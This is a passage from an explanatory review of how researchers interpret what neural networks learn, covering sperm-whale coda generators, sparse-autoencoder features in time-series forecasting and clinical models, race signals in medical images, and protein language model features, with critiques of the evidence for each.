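- The discriminator tries to distinguish artificial codas from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic sounds.
- The third network tries to recover the five bits from the artificial coda alone, which pushes the generator to give each code an audible effect.

The five bits are inputs that the designers set aside, not features found by an SAE, but the test works like steering. During training, each bit was either 0 or 1. Within that range, several bits affected the same properties of the sound. So the researchers raised one bit at a time as high as 12.5, far outside anything the generator had seen, because at such values a bit's main effect tends to drown out its side effects. They repeated this with the same 2,500 sets of random numbers at every setting and calculated the average change

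$$\hat{\tau}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,Y_i(t) - Y_i(t')\,\bigr]$$

where $N$ is 2,500, $Y_i(t)$ is a measured property of the coda from the $i$-th set of random numbers when the bit equals $t$, and $t'$ is a baseline setting. The measured properties were the number of clicks, their spacing and regularity, their average frequency, and how much that frequency varies within a coda.

Bit 1 mainly controlled the number of clicks. Above the training range, each unit added to it produced 0.079 more clicks on average, while raising any other bit reduced the number. Codas with more clicks were also more regular and more tightly spaced. The same is true of real codas, although the training data contained none with more than five clicks. This agreement is encouraging, but the click-counting software may have exaggerated the regularity, because it chose the most evenly spaced reading when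 a noisy coda had several possible ones.

Each unit added to bit 0 raised the average frequency by about 129 Hz, while the other bits changed it by between −15 and +11 Hz. Bit 3 made the frequency vary more from click to click. Biologists had not previously treated the average frequency or its variation between clicks as likely to carry meaning.

The experiment shows what the generator learned to control, but two limitations keep it from showing what whales communicate. The researchers could detect only properties they had thought to measure, so a bit that controlled something else would have seemed to do nothing. The training also rewards any variation that is realistic and easy to recover, so the generator can use any differences in codas caused by the whale's depth or the microphone's position.

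### What real recordings showed

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues followed up the network's result in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) by looking for frequency patterns in real codas, recorded by tags attached to the whales. When they removed the silences between clicks, a difference between codas became visible in frequency plots. It also became audible to people, according to Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. Some codas have one strong frequency peak below 10 kHz, at about 5.8 kHz, while others have two, at about 3.8 and 6.6 kHz. The researchers named these a-codas and i-codas, respectively, by analogy with human speech. In 78% of codas, every click was of the same type.

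Beguš and colleagues argue that whales probably control the difference between the two types, since a random or external cause should mix them within a coda. But a cause that changes slowly would affect every click in a two-second coda alike. Depth could be such a cause, and its correlation with peak frequency is 0.59. They counter that both types occur at various depths and that, in one session, tags on two different whales recorded nearly the same frequencies from the same calls.

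Luke Rendell, a marine biologist who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, told Science News that the pattern could still be an artefact. Each click is a rapid series of pulses, and overlapping pulses can create ripples in a recording that resemble frequency peaks. Beguš and colleagues' click-by-click analysis partly addresses this concern because it stops 1.5 milliseconds after the first pulse peaks, and the second pulse arrives an average of 3.1 milliseconds after the first. An echo that arrives sooner could still interfere. A delay of about 0.35 milliseconds, or roughly half a metre of extra path in water, would produce peaks 2.8 kHz apart.

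The blog post *how articulate are the whales* argues for such an echo inside the whale's head. Its author reanalysed the public data, expecting the two types to disappear under different settings, but they held up well. The author therefore accepts the pattern but attributes it to sound reflecting off an air sac, arguing that no muscle could reshape a click lasting 5 milliseconds. Commenters replied that a whale could shape its air passages before a click, much as a singer shapes the mouth before a note. If so, the pattern could be both an echo and under the whale's control.

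Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* that the two types follow rules. According to Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, one common rhythm is split evenly between a-codas and i-codas, while other rhythms are mostly a-codas. A-codas also last longer, and when a whale switches type, the first click of the new coda sometimes still matches the previous one. These rules make random recording noise a less likely explanation. The study is not an independent replication, because its recordings, made from 2014 to 2018 (ScienceAlert, *scientists found human speech like patterns in sperm whale clicks*), come from the same field project as the network's training data. Beguš told Science News that recordings made by other laboratories with different equipment show the same two types, but that work was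 unpublished at the time.

Even a pattern that whales control may not carry a message. Stephanie King, another marine biologist, suspects that it reflects how alert or relaxed the animal is. That could also explain some of the rules, if alert whales sound different and prefer different rhythms. Shane Gero, an author of all three whale studies, agrees that the pattern might encode emotional state. His team is now recording where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each type of call. Rendell's objection was that whales show no sign of responding to the difference. Addressing it requires another kind of evidence, such as playing both types to whales and comparing their reactions.

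## Sensor and time-series features tested by forecast error

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity use or the voltage of a heartbeat. Forecasting models allow a check that wasn't available for the image and audio models, because later measurements show how wrong a forecast was. Researchers can ablate a feature and measure how much the error grows. As with any ablation, the result shows how much the model depends on the feature, but not what the feature encodes.

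### What the model receives

Chronos is a time-series foundation model, meaning it learned from many kinds of series and can forecast new ones without further training. It rescales each series, sorts every value into one of 4,096 bins and treats the bins as tokens, much as a language model treats words. It receives neither the quantity's name nor its units. A temperature that climbs from 20 to 22 degrees and a price that climbs from 200 to 220 dollars can therefore become the same tokens.

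A person can see nearly all of a model's input in a plot, but can seldom tell from it what a feature responds to. If a feature fires at 8 a.m. in ten plots of hourly electricity use, it could be responding to high values, rising values, a point in the daily cycle or the time since the last peak, because every plot contains all four.

Medical traces are hard to read, even for experts. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, the decisive details can last milliseconds and be spread over twelve simultaneous traces. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) point out in *CADENCE* that reading ECGs takes years of training and that physicians still make many errors.

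### Ablating features in Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained SAEs at six points in a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos. Three were in the encoder, which reads the series, at blocks 5 (early), 11 (middle) and 23 (final). The other three were in the decoder, which produces the forecast. Each SAE had 8,192 features and kept the 64 strongest at each time step.

Mishra ran artificial signals with known trends, cycles, sudden shifts and noise through the model, then labeled each feature with the property its activation correlated with most strongly, or "unknown" if no correlation was strong enough. Only 17.2% of the features got a label other than "unknown".

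Mishra then ablated features one at a time while Chronos forecast real readings from electricity transformers, a standard test collection called ETT. Chronos produces several possible futures rather than one, so the error measure has to judge a whole set of guesses. Mishra used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

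Here $y$ is the value that occurred, and $X$ and $X'$ are two guesses drawn at random from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance from the guesses to the truth. The second lowers the score when the guesses are spread out, so a wide forecast scores better than a narrow one whose guesses are equally far from the truth on average. For a single guess, CRPS is the absolute error.

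Suppose the guesses are 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the true value is 10. The average distance to the truth is 2 and the average distance between two guesses is 2.5. CRPS is the first number minus half the second, so it is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. If ablating a feature moves the guesses to 18, 20, 22 and 24, the average distance to the truth rises to 11 and CRPS becomes 11 − 1.25 = 9.75. The feature's score, ΔCRPS, is the increase, 9.

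All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse. The largest change, 38.61, came from feature 4616 in the middle of the encoder. The table shows results for 64 features in each encoder layer. Its last column gives CRPS as Mishra removed them cumulatively, up to all 64.

| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Median ΔCRPS | Mean ΔCRPS | Largest ΔCRPS | CRPS during cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
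| Early | 4.9% | 0.95 | 3.05 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 1.26 | 5.15 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Final | 59.8% | 2.98 | 3.73 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |

Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters to the forecast, but a missing control weakens this claim. To ablate a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, so it can worsen the forecast even with no feature removed. Mishra compared the result only with the original model and did not report a run with the full reconstruction.

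A larger sweep of 200 features in the final encoder layer suggests that using the SAE itself adds much of the measured error. The average ΔCRPS was 2.37, the largest was 2.44, and the standard deviation was only 0.03. Two hundred features are unlikely to be almost equally important, but a fixed increase in error from using the SAE would produce this pattern. Removing all 200 together also left CRPS almost unchanged, at 3.58 compared with 3.59 at the start.

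An increase in error that is the same for every feature can't explain why feature 4616 scored so far above others in its layer. But its exact score is doubtful because it comes from a quick sweep that used 256 stretches of data and four forecasts for each. In the final layer, the largest change was 11.65 in the quick sweep but 2.44 in a larger one, and Mishra did not run the larger sweep on the middle layer. Removing 64 middle-layer features together, apparently including 4616, also raised CRPS by only about 23. That rise is still large, so the model probably depends on some of these features.

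### Easy to name but unimportant

Mishra claims that the features that are easiest to name matter least. The final encoder layer has by far the most labels, but its largest effect from a single feature is the smallest of the three layers, and removing 64 of its features improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that this layer of Chronos contains general-purpose features that don't suit the ETT data.

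The evidence for this claim is weak. It compares three whole layers, not named and unnamed features within a layer. The pattern also depends on the measure used. The final layer has the smallest maximum effect but the largest median effect, while the early layer, which has the fewest labels, has the smallest median effect. The medians probably include error from reconstruction that differs by layer, so they don't settle the question either. The improvement of 0.89 shrank to 0.01 in the larger sweep, which suggests that removing these features makes no difference rather than helping.

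Being able to label a high share of a layer's features doesn't show that the layer is important, and researchers who study only the features they can name may miss the ones a forecast depends on most.

### Signals with known properties

Mishra's labels depend on synthetic signals, which replace human perception with the experimenter's knowledge of how the input was made. For example, an experimenter can generate

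$$x_t = 0.5\,t + 3\sin(2\pi t/24) + \text{noise}$$

and know that the series rises by 0.5 per hour and has a daily cycle of height 3. Changing 0.5 to 0.8 and reusing the same noise gives a second series that differs only in its trend. If a feature's activation changes, the trend must be responsible.

This also makes it easy to test rival labels. In the middle encoder layer, Mishra labelled 1,024 features as detecting upward shifts and fewer than ten as detecting downward shifts. This imbalance is odd for a layer that supposedly detects sudden changes. Many of the 1,024 may instead respond to high values, which also follow an upward shift. A signal that climbs slowly to the same height would distinguish the two labels, because a shift detector should not respond to it.

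In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine forecasting models, including a newer version of Chronos, on matched pairs of synthetic series. They checked whether a probe could read a property from the activations and whether the forecast changed correctly when the property changed. A response score of 1 means the forecast changed as much as that of a reference forecaster given the formula, 0 means no matching change, and a negative score means a change in the wrong direction.

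Probes scored above 0.95 relative to the reference in 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, but the median response score was only 0.46. In eight of the models, a probe could recover a series' slope almost perfectly, yet in three of those eight, a steeper past slope moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

A feature that passes tests on synthetic signals may encode something else in real data. Synthetic signals usually vary one property at a time, while real series vary in many at once. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained probes on seven kinds of simple signal and found that the probes became less accurate on mixtures. Real series can also contain patterns the experimenter never thought to generate. For example, a feature labelled "upward shift" might respond mainly to sensor recalibration, which no synthetic signal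 in the test set resembles.

Yang and colleagues found that the background data can reverse a result. When they added the same kind of trend, at the same relative strength, to three real datasets, the response score was 0.89 for electricity use and 0.71 for weather, but −0.62 for one of the ETT series. They tested forecasts rather than single features, but the same problem could affect the Chronos study, which labelled features on synthetic signals and ablated them on ETT. Mishra did not report whether the labels still fit the ETT data.

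Researchers can avoid this gap by measuring properties in the real data. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, did this for PatchTST, a smaller forecasting model, and found two features whose activation correlated with the steepness of the real series at 0.74 and 0.72. They also measured ablation effects against the SAE's reconstruction, which excludes the fixed reconstruction error that probably inflated the Chronos results. They compared each feature with a control that fired about as often but tracked the property less well. For features shared across variables, ablation shifted the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as ablating the control did. For features tied to a single variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others. Liu and Xie chose these features because they correlated well, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

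Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features match clinical measurements. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared six ECG models using 49 such measurements. On one large hospital collection, the SAEs reconstructed HuBERT-ECG's activations best, but ECG-JEPA's individual features matched the measurements best.

### Clinical labels added after discovery

Hospital records combine many series, which makes features even harder to read from plots. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. The records cover up to 135 variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses. Yeo and colleagues designed their SAE to give each feature a short list of variables and up to four time windows, so a reader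 knows where to look.

The SAE learned its features without medical labels. A language model then named each feature from its top three variables, example patients and its association with death. It gave the name "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" to a feature that combines low carbon dioxide in the blood with a strongly negative base excess. Patients in whom this feature was active had 5.5 times the odds of dying.

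Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the labels, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but they agreed only moderately with one another. They judged each label only against the evidence used to produce it, as did the experts who rated Faisal and colleagues' sound labels. Duan and colleagues tested their descriptions of ECG features more strictly, by checking whether each description predicted activations on new recordings.

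Some labels are more specific than the listed variables support. Clinicians objected to "Cardiogenic Shock", for example, because the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. Other labels are incomplete. The acidosis feature also includes a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often have acidosis. A feature for stable blood pressure gives weight to a marker of heart failure that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

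Two further tests address the features themselves:

- **Ablation.** Removing the 26 features that ranked as most important for a prediction changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 drawn at random from the same selected set. The ranking is therefore informative.
- **Retraining.** When Yeo and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their top three variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. But the correlation between how strongly matched features fired across patients was only 0.41. Two features can thus have the same ingredients, and probably similar labels, while picking out rather different patients.

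The method also held up fairly well on later patients, but they came from the same hospital as the training data.

A language-model judge usually preferred written explanations based on these features to explanations based on lists of important measurements. Without the labels, the judge no longer clearly preferred the feature-based explanations. Much of their apparent advantage therefore came from the labels' fluent medical wording, which a wrong label can also have.

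### What a causal explanation must predict

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues argue in *TimeSAE* (2026) that researchers often confuse what a model encodes with why it makes a prediction. In their view, an explanation has to predict what the model will do, and a feature doesn't qualify just because it is sparse.

The explanation must contain enough information to recover the model's output. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the input series into a few active concepts and rebuilds the series from them. The model's forecast from the rebuilt series should be almost the same as its forecast from the original.

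The explanation must also rank the effects of concepts correctly. A concept's effect is the average change in the model's output when someone alters only that concept. Suppose that removing the daily cycle from a series changes a forecast by 5 units and removing the trend changes it by 2. Estimates of 4 and 3 pass because they keep this order, while estimates of 2 and 3 fail. Oublal and colleagues prove that the order is preserved when the approximation errors are small enough. In this example, an error of less than 1.5 in each estimate is small enough.

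On synthetic data with known answers, the full method scored 0.741 out of 1 at finding the time steps that determine the output, compared with 0.521 for a plain SAE. The paper gives the same 0.741 for an ETT series, so one of them may be a copying error. Training on that series and testing on another lowered the score to 0.641.

The paper separately measures faithfulness by removing the relevant concepts and recording how far the output moves from the model's original output. Like ΔCRPS in the Chronos study, this measure includes any effect of imperfect reconstruction, so a worse reconstruction could raise the score.

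TimeSAE also never uses the model's activations, so two models that always make the same forecasts would get the same explanation, even if they computed those forecasts differently. The method can test whether a proposed cause predicts a model's behaviour, but not whether the model has an internal feature for that cause.

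## Medical images with signals doctors cannot see

A neural network can extract information from a chest X-ray that a trained radiologist looking at the same image can't. The best-known example is the patient's race, which models predict from X-rays with high accuracy even though radiologists generally consider the task almost impossible.

### Race prediction from X-rays and scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it (0.5 is guessing). On three collections of chest X-rays, models scored 0.94 to 0.99 for Black patients, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on a collection they had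 not been trained on. Models scored 0.96 on chest CT scans, about 0.9 on X-rays of the neck and hand, and 0.81 on mammograms.

To look for a familiar explanation, the researchers then tested how well each suspected cause predicted race without the image, and how well models predicted race from images with parts removed.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
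| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas (mostly bone) clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Images with the most influential regions hidden | 0.67 or more |

Models still predicted race with an AUC above 0.95 on images shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and they beat chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. The researchers also filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray, but models still predicted race from it.

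Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible. Their tests rule out each candidate as the sole cause, but many weak cues can add up. If the cues were independent and normally distributed, about 35 of them with an AUC of 0.61 each would together reach 0.95. One result fits poorly with the claim that disease plays little part. When the researchers trained a model on data with equal disease rates across groups, its AUC was only 0.75, a drop they don't discuss. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, which could explain some of the drop.

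### Where the signal comes from

Later studies have found several sources, none of which explains the whole result. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an X-ray's shades of grey, rather than its shapes, encode race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that the 2023 study found a histogram was enough to predict race. A histogram counts how many pixels have each shade but does not record where they are, so radiologists would not think to read one.

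The shades of grey in a chest x-ray depend partly on how staff take it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced part of the racial signal to such technical choices, including the angle of view. Correcting for them also made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups.

Studies of heart scans also suggest that models predict race from something other than the heart's anatomy. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used heart ultrasound. Their models predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between hospitals. They attribute the models' limited success to confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between the groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, reports very accurate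 prediction, even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The models relied mostly on fat under the skin and on imaging artefacts. Outside imaging, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, automated the search for a signal's source. Their system writes captions for X-rays, proposes differences between two groups of images and ranks the proposals by how well they separate the groups. They applied it to X-rays that a race classifier had confidently sorted into White and Asian patients. Most of the differences it listed were procedural, such as the position of an implanted catheter's tip. The system also described the Asian patients' X-rays as normal more often. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely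 drive race prediction.

I think this goes further than the evidence. Nobody removed the catheters from the images to see whether the classifier's predictions changed. Gichoya and colleagues' models could work from a single ninth of an image, which would often not include a catheter tip. The system also describes images in the language of radiology reports, so it is unlikely to propose a shift in grey levels that no report mentions. On a benchmark of differences that radiologists had already confirmed, its top answer was right 47% of the time, and 23% for the hardest cases.

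### Whether diagnostic models use race

A model that can learn to predict race may not use race when it diagnoses pneumonia. Sutariya and Petersen trained models to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze the models and trained a probe for race on their activations. The probe reached an AUC of only 0.64. They cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who compared diagnostic models with a control model trained on everyday photographs and found that they carried about the same amount of information about race. The training task matters, however. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of Gichoya and colleagues' study, reports AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90 for a model trained to recognise individual patients, a task in which any stable trait of a person is useful.

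Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the signal by cropping images to a box around the lungs. Cropping made no difference at the hospital that supplied the training data. At another hospital, it lowered the probe's AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 while barely reducing diagnostic performance. They interpret the drop in AUC as weaker encoding of race, but they had trained the probe on data from the first hospital, so it may just have transferred less well.

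A diagnostic model can treat groups differently even if it is equally good at telling sick from healthy patients within each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant race difference in AUC in any of them when comparing patients within each hospital. But at a shared decision threshold, the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged as ill differed significantly by race in 114 models. This happens when one group's scores are slightly higher than another's. Comparing only patients of similar age with the same X-ray view reduced the number to 88, so age and view explain only part of the difference.

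Such results show unequal errors but don't show that race caused them. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis from brain MRI, tested this more directly by training models on datasets with different racial and sex imbalances. It found that models could learn either attribute as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but it does not show how often hospital models do so.

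### Changing one attribute at a time

Heatmaps help little when a signal is spread across the whole image, because they show which regions affect a model's prediction but not what in those regions matters. A counterfactual image is more informative. It is a copy of a real image, altered to show what would have to be different for the model's prediction to change.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, combined counterfactual images with a panel of experts. They studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outside of the eye. Their method has four steps:

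1. **Train a classifier.** If it predicts the target well, the images must contain relevant information.
2. **Train a generator.** An encoder compresses each image, and a generator called StylEx rebuilds it.
3. **Find attributes.** The researchers adjust the generator's internal settings one at a time and keep those that move the classifier's prediction.
4. **Interpret them.** The panel watches animations in which one attribute grows or shrinks, and proposes what it is and why it helps the classifier.

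The generator learns by minimising

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ penalises unrealistic images, $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ penalises visible differences from the original, and $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ penalises differences between the classifier's responses to the copy and the original. Without $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$, the generator could leave out details that people hardly notice but the classifier depends on.

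The generator has 5,952 settings. Lang and colleagues discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes, then moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. They kept a setting if it changed the prediction by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction in enough of the images. This left three to nine attributes per task.

The procedure resembles steering, but it acts on the generator rather than the classifier. Like TimeSAE, it therefore can't show which of the classifier's internal features are responsible.

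### What the panel concluded

The X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists (one also an expert on technology and society), a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The clinicians first described what changed in the images. The social scientists, who could see those notes, then added their interpretations. Everyone reviewed the notes and relevant literature before a joint discussion.

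| Prediction | What raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Bedside X-rays of sicker patients |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounding by sex |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Sickest patients had left the dataset |
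| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Black race | More visible bones | Bone density, for unknown reasons |
| Black race | Lower collarbones | Possibly the patient's position |

The known signs are positive controls, which show that the method can recover what doctors already recognise. The eyeliner result shows why the panel included more than clinicians and engineers. The engineers saw only eye makeup. An ophthalmologist pointed out that low haemoglobin is more common in women, who are also more likely to wear makeup. The classifier also predicted sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its estimate that the patient was female, which fits this explanation. The social scientists asked whether the pattern would hold for other age groups, skin tones and eyeliner colours.

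The pale ring around the cornea was more puzzling because it becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, yet a thicker ring made the model less likely to predict high blood sugar. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that its patients came from an eye-screening programme that referred the sickest elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

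The panel had more trouble with the collarbones, which sit higher on bedside X-rays. Black patients are hospitalised more often, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. One possible reason is that bedside-type images made up a larger share of White patients' images in this dataset (75.9%, against 68.9% for Black patients). That difference fits the result but is small, and a model given only the type of view would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.535. The panel could have explained either result, so its explanation needs a separate test. Lang and colleagues recommend further investigation.

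### Dermatologists and skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, made the experts' part of the process more systematic. They studied five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Unlike StylEx, the generator could change several attributes at once.

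The generator also had to avoid irrelevant changes. An earlier version of the technique compared each artificial image with real images that received the same prediction, which made the generator more likely to copy anything those images shared, even if the classifier didn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared artificial images with real images regardless of their predictions.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected images with visible artefacts. They examined the remaining image pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had labelled malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped those descriptions into a list, which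 the dermatologists used for the rest. This produced thousands of responses.

All five classifiers relied on how dark the lesion was, as dermatologists do. They also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards malignant, most noticeably in a classifier trained only on light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting, because the generator can mix the two.

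DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of one attribute, pinker colour, with a separate experiment. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images by a set amount and recorded the classifiers' predictions. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, which matched the dermatologists' findings. This is strong evidence because the test did not depend on the generator or on anyone's judgement. But colour is unusually easy to edit. No reliable tool could add or remove most of the other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without changing something else.

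### Agreement and truth

The dermatology study measured how often the experts and a classifier chose the same image as more malignant, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. The classifier that agreed best with the dermatologists, an app named Scanoma, was not the most accurate, so closer agreement with experts does not guarantee higher accuracy.

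Agreement among experts has the same weakness. Two dermatologists with similar training may give a change the same wrong name. The X-ray panel's consensus is even less independent, because its members saw the clinicians' notes before forming their own views. Six of the paper's authors took part in the panel sessions.

Experts also tend to report what they have words for. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists write anything, but acknowledge that human biases may still have obscured patterns specific to AI. In Lang and colleagues' study, the selection of attributes made this problem worse. Of the 42 attributes that passed the automatic filter, the panel discussed 15, including only three of the nine for race. One expert in each field had chosen them partly because they were visually clear and physiologically plausible. An attribute that no doctor understands would probably fail both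 tests. Lang and colleagues report that experts could see some changes in the animations but could not describe or explain them. These changes may be the most interesting to anyone looking for unknown signals.

Even a correct description may not identify what the classifier's prediction depends on. In Lang and colleagues' study, more visible bones raised the prediction of Black race, but Gichoya and colleagues' models still reached an AUC of about 0.95 after most of the bone information was removed. These were different models, but one model could produce both results if it could also use other cues. A panel watching one attribute at a time cannot detect such backup cues.

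A panel is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses. Its members proposed confounders that engineers alone would probably have missed. Some proposals led to quick checks against the data, but testing most of the others would require new data, such as X-rays of the same patients taken in both positions.

### Scoring explanations by expert concepts

Assembling a panel of experts for every model is slow, so some researchers have tried to record expert concepts once and reuse them. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) provides datasets from medicine, psychology and cosmology, with measures of how well automatically extracted features match those that experts in each field use. *T-FIX* (2025), by Havaldar, You and colleagues, including surgeons, cardiologists and physicists, extends the idea to written explanations.

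Such scores are useful when an explanation has to make sense to a doctor, but like label scores, they can't distinguish a meaningless feature from an unfamiliar one. For example, a benchmark might score a feature by its overlap with a region that radiologists consider important, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the radiologists' region has 200 pixels, and Feature A covers 180 pixels with 150 of them inside the region, Feature A scores 150/230, or 0.65. Feature B measures the balance of grey levels across the whole 1,000-pixel image, so it scores 200/1,000, or 0.2. Feature B would get the same score whether it predicted the outcome perfectly or not at all, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome. A developer who trained models to score well would have a reason to remove Feature B.

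*The FIX Benchmark* acknowledges that its lists don't cover every expert feature and that experts may disagree about some of them. It also suggests training models on only the features that match expert concepts and reporting their accuracy. If these models were less accurate than one trained on all the features, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much useful information lies outside the experts' concepts.

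## Protein and DNA features matched to biological databases

Biologists have spent decades recording what different parts of proteins and genomes do, and researchers can compare a feature's activity with those records. This helps because people can't see much in a protein sequence or a stretch of DNA, whereas the radiologists and dermatologists in the medical studies could at least see that something in an image had changed.

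### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each amino acid as a letter. The sequence of insulin, for example, begins MALWMRLLPLLA. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up touching. A person reading the letters can tell almost nothing about the protein's shape or function.

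A protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids, usually about 15% of a sequence, from the rest. To do this well, it has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, including those far apart in the sequence that touch in the folded protein. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that such models mostly store combinations that evolution has preserved, rather than the physics of folding.

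### Comparing features with Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. It has six layers of 320 neurons, and they trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each layer. For reference annotations, they took 50,000 proteins and 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database. The concepts included binding sites, structural motifs and particular domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function).

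They first rescaled each feature so that its strongest activation was 1. They then counted it as "on" wherever its activation passed a threshold, trying five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, and compared those positions with the database. Precision, $P$, is the share of "on" positions that lie inside an annotated region. Recall, $R$, is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is on at least once. The two combine into

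$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is high only if both are high.

Suppose 20 proteins each contain one domain of a certain type, 100 amino acids long. A feature is on at 50 positions, 40 of which lie inside these domains. The 40 positions are spread over 16 of the 20 domains. Precision is 40/50 and recall is 16/20, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If recall instead counted amino acids, it would be 40/2,000, or 0.02, and F1 would be 0.04.

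Counting domains rather than amino acids makes sense because many features are more specific than the annotations. One feature fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. In the test data, it fired in all 45 of these domains and nowhere else, yet its recall per amino acid was 0.011. Its adjusted score is perfect, but the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" only describes where the feature fires, not what is special about those two positions.

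In the best layer, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features with an F1 above 0.5, covering up to 143 concepts. Single neurons produced at most 46 matches, covering 15 concepts. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, perhaps from the version of the study that *Nature Methods* published.

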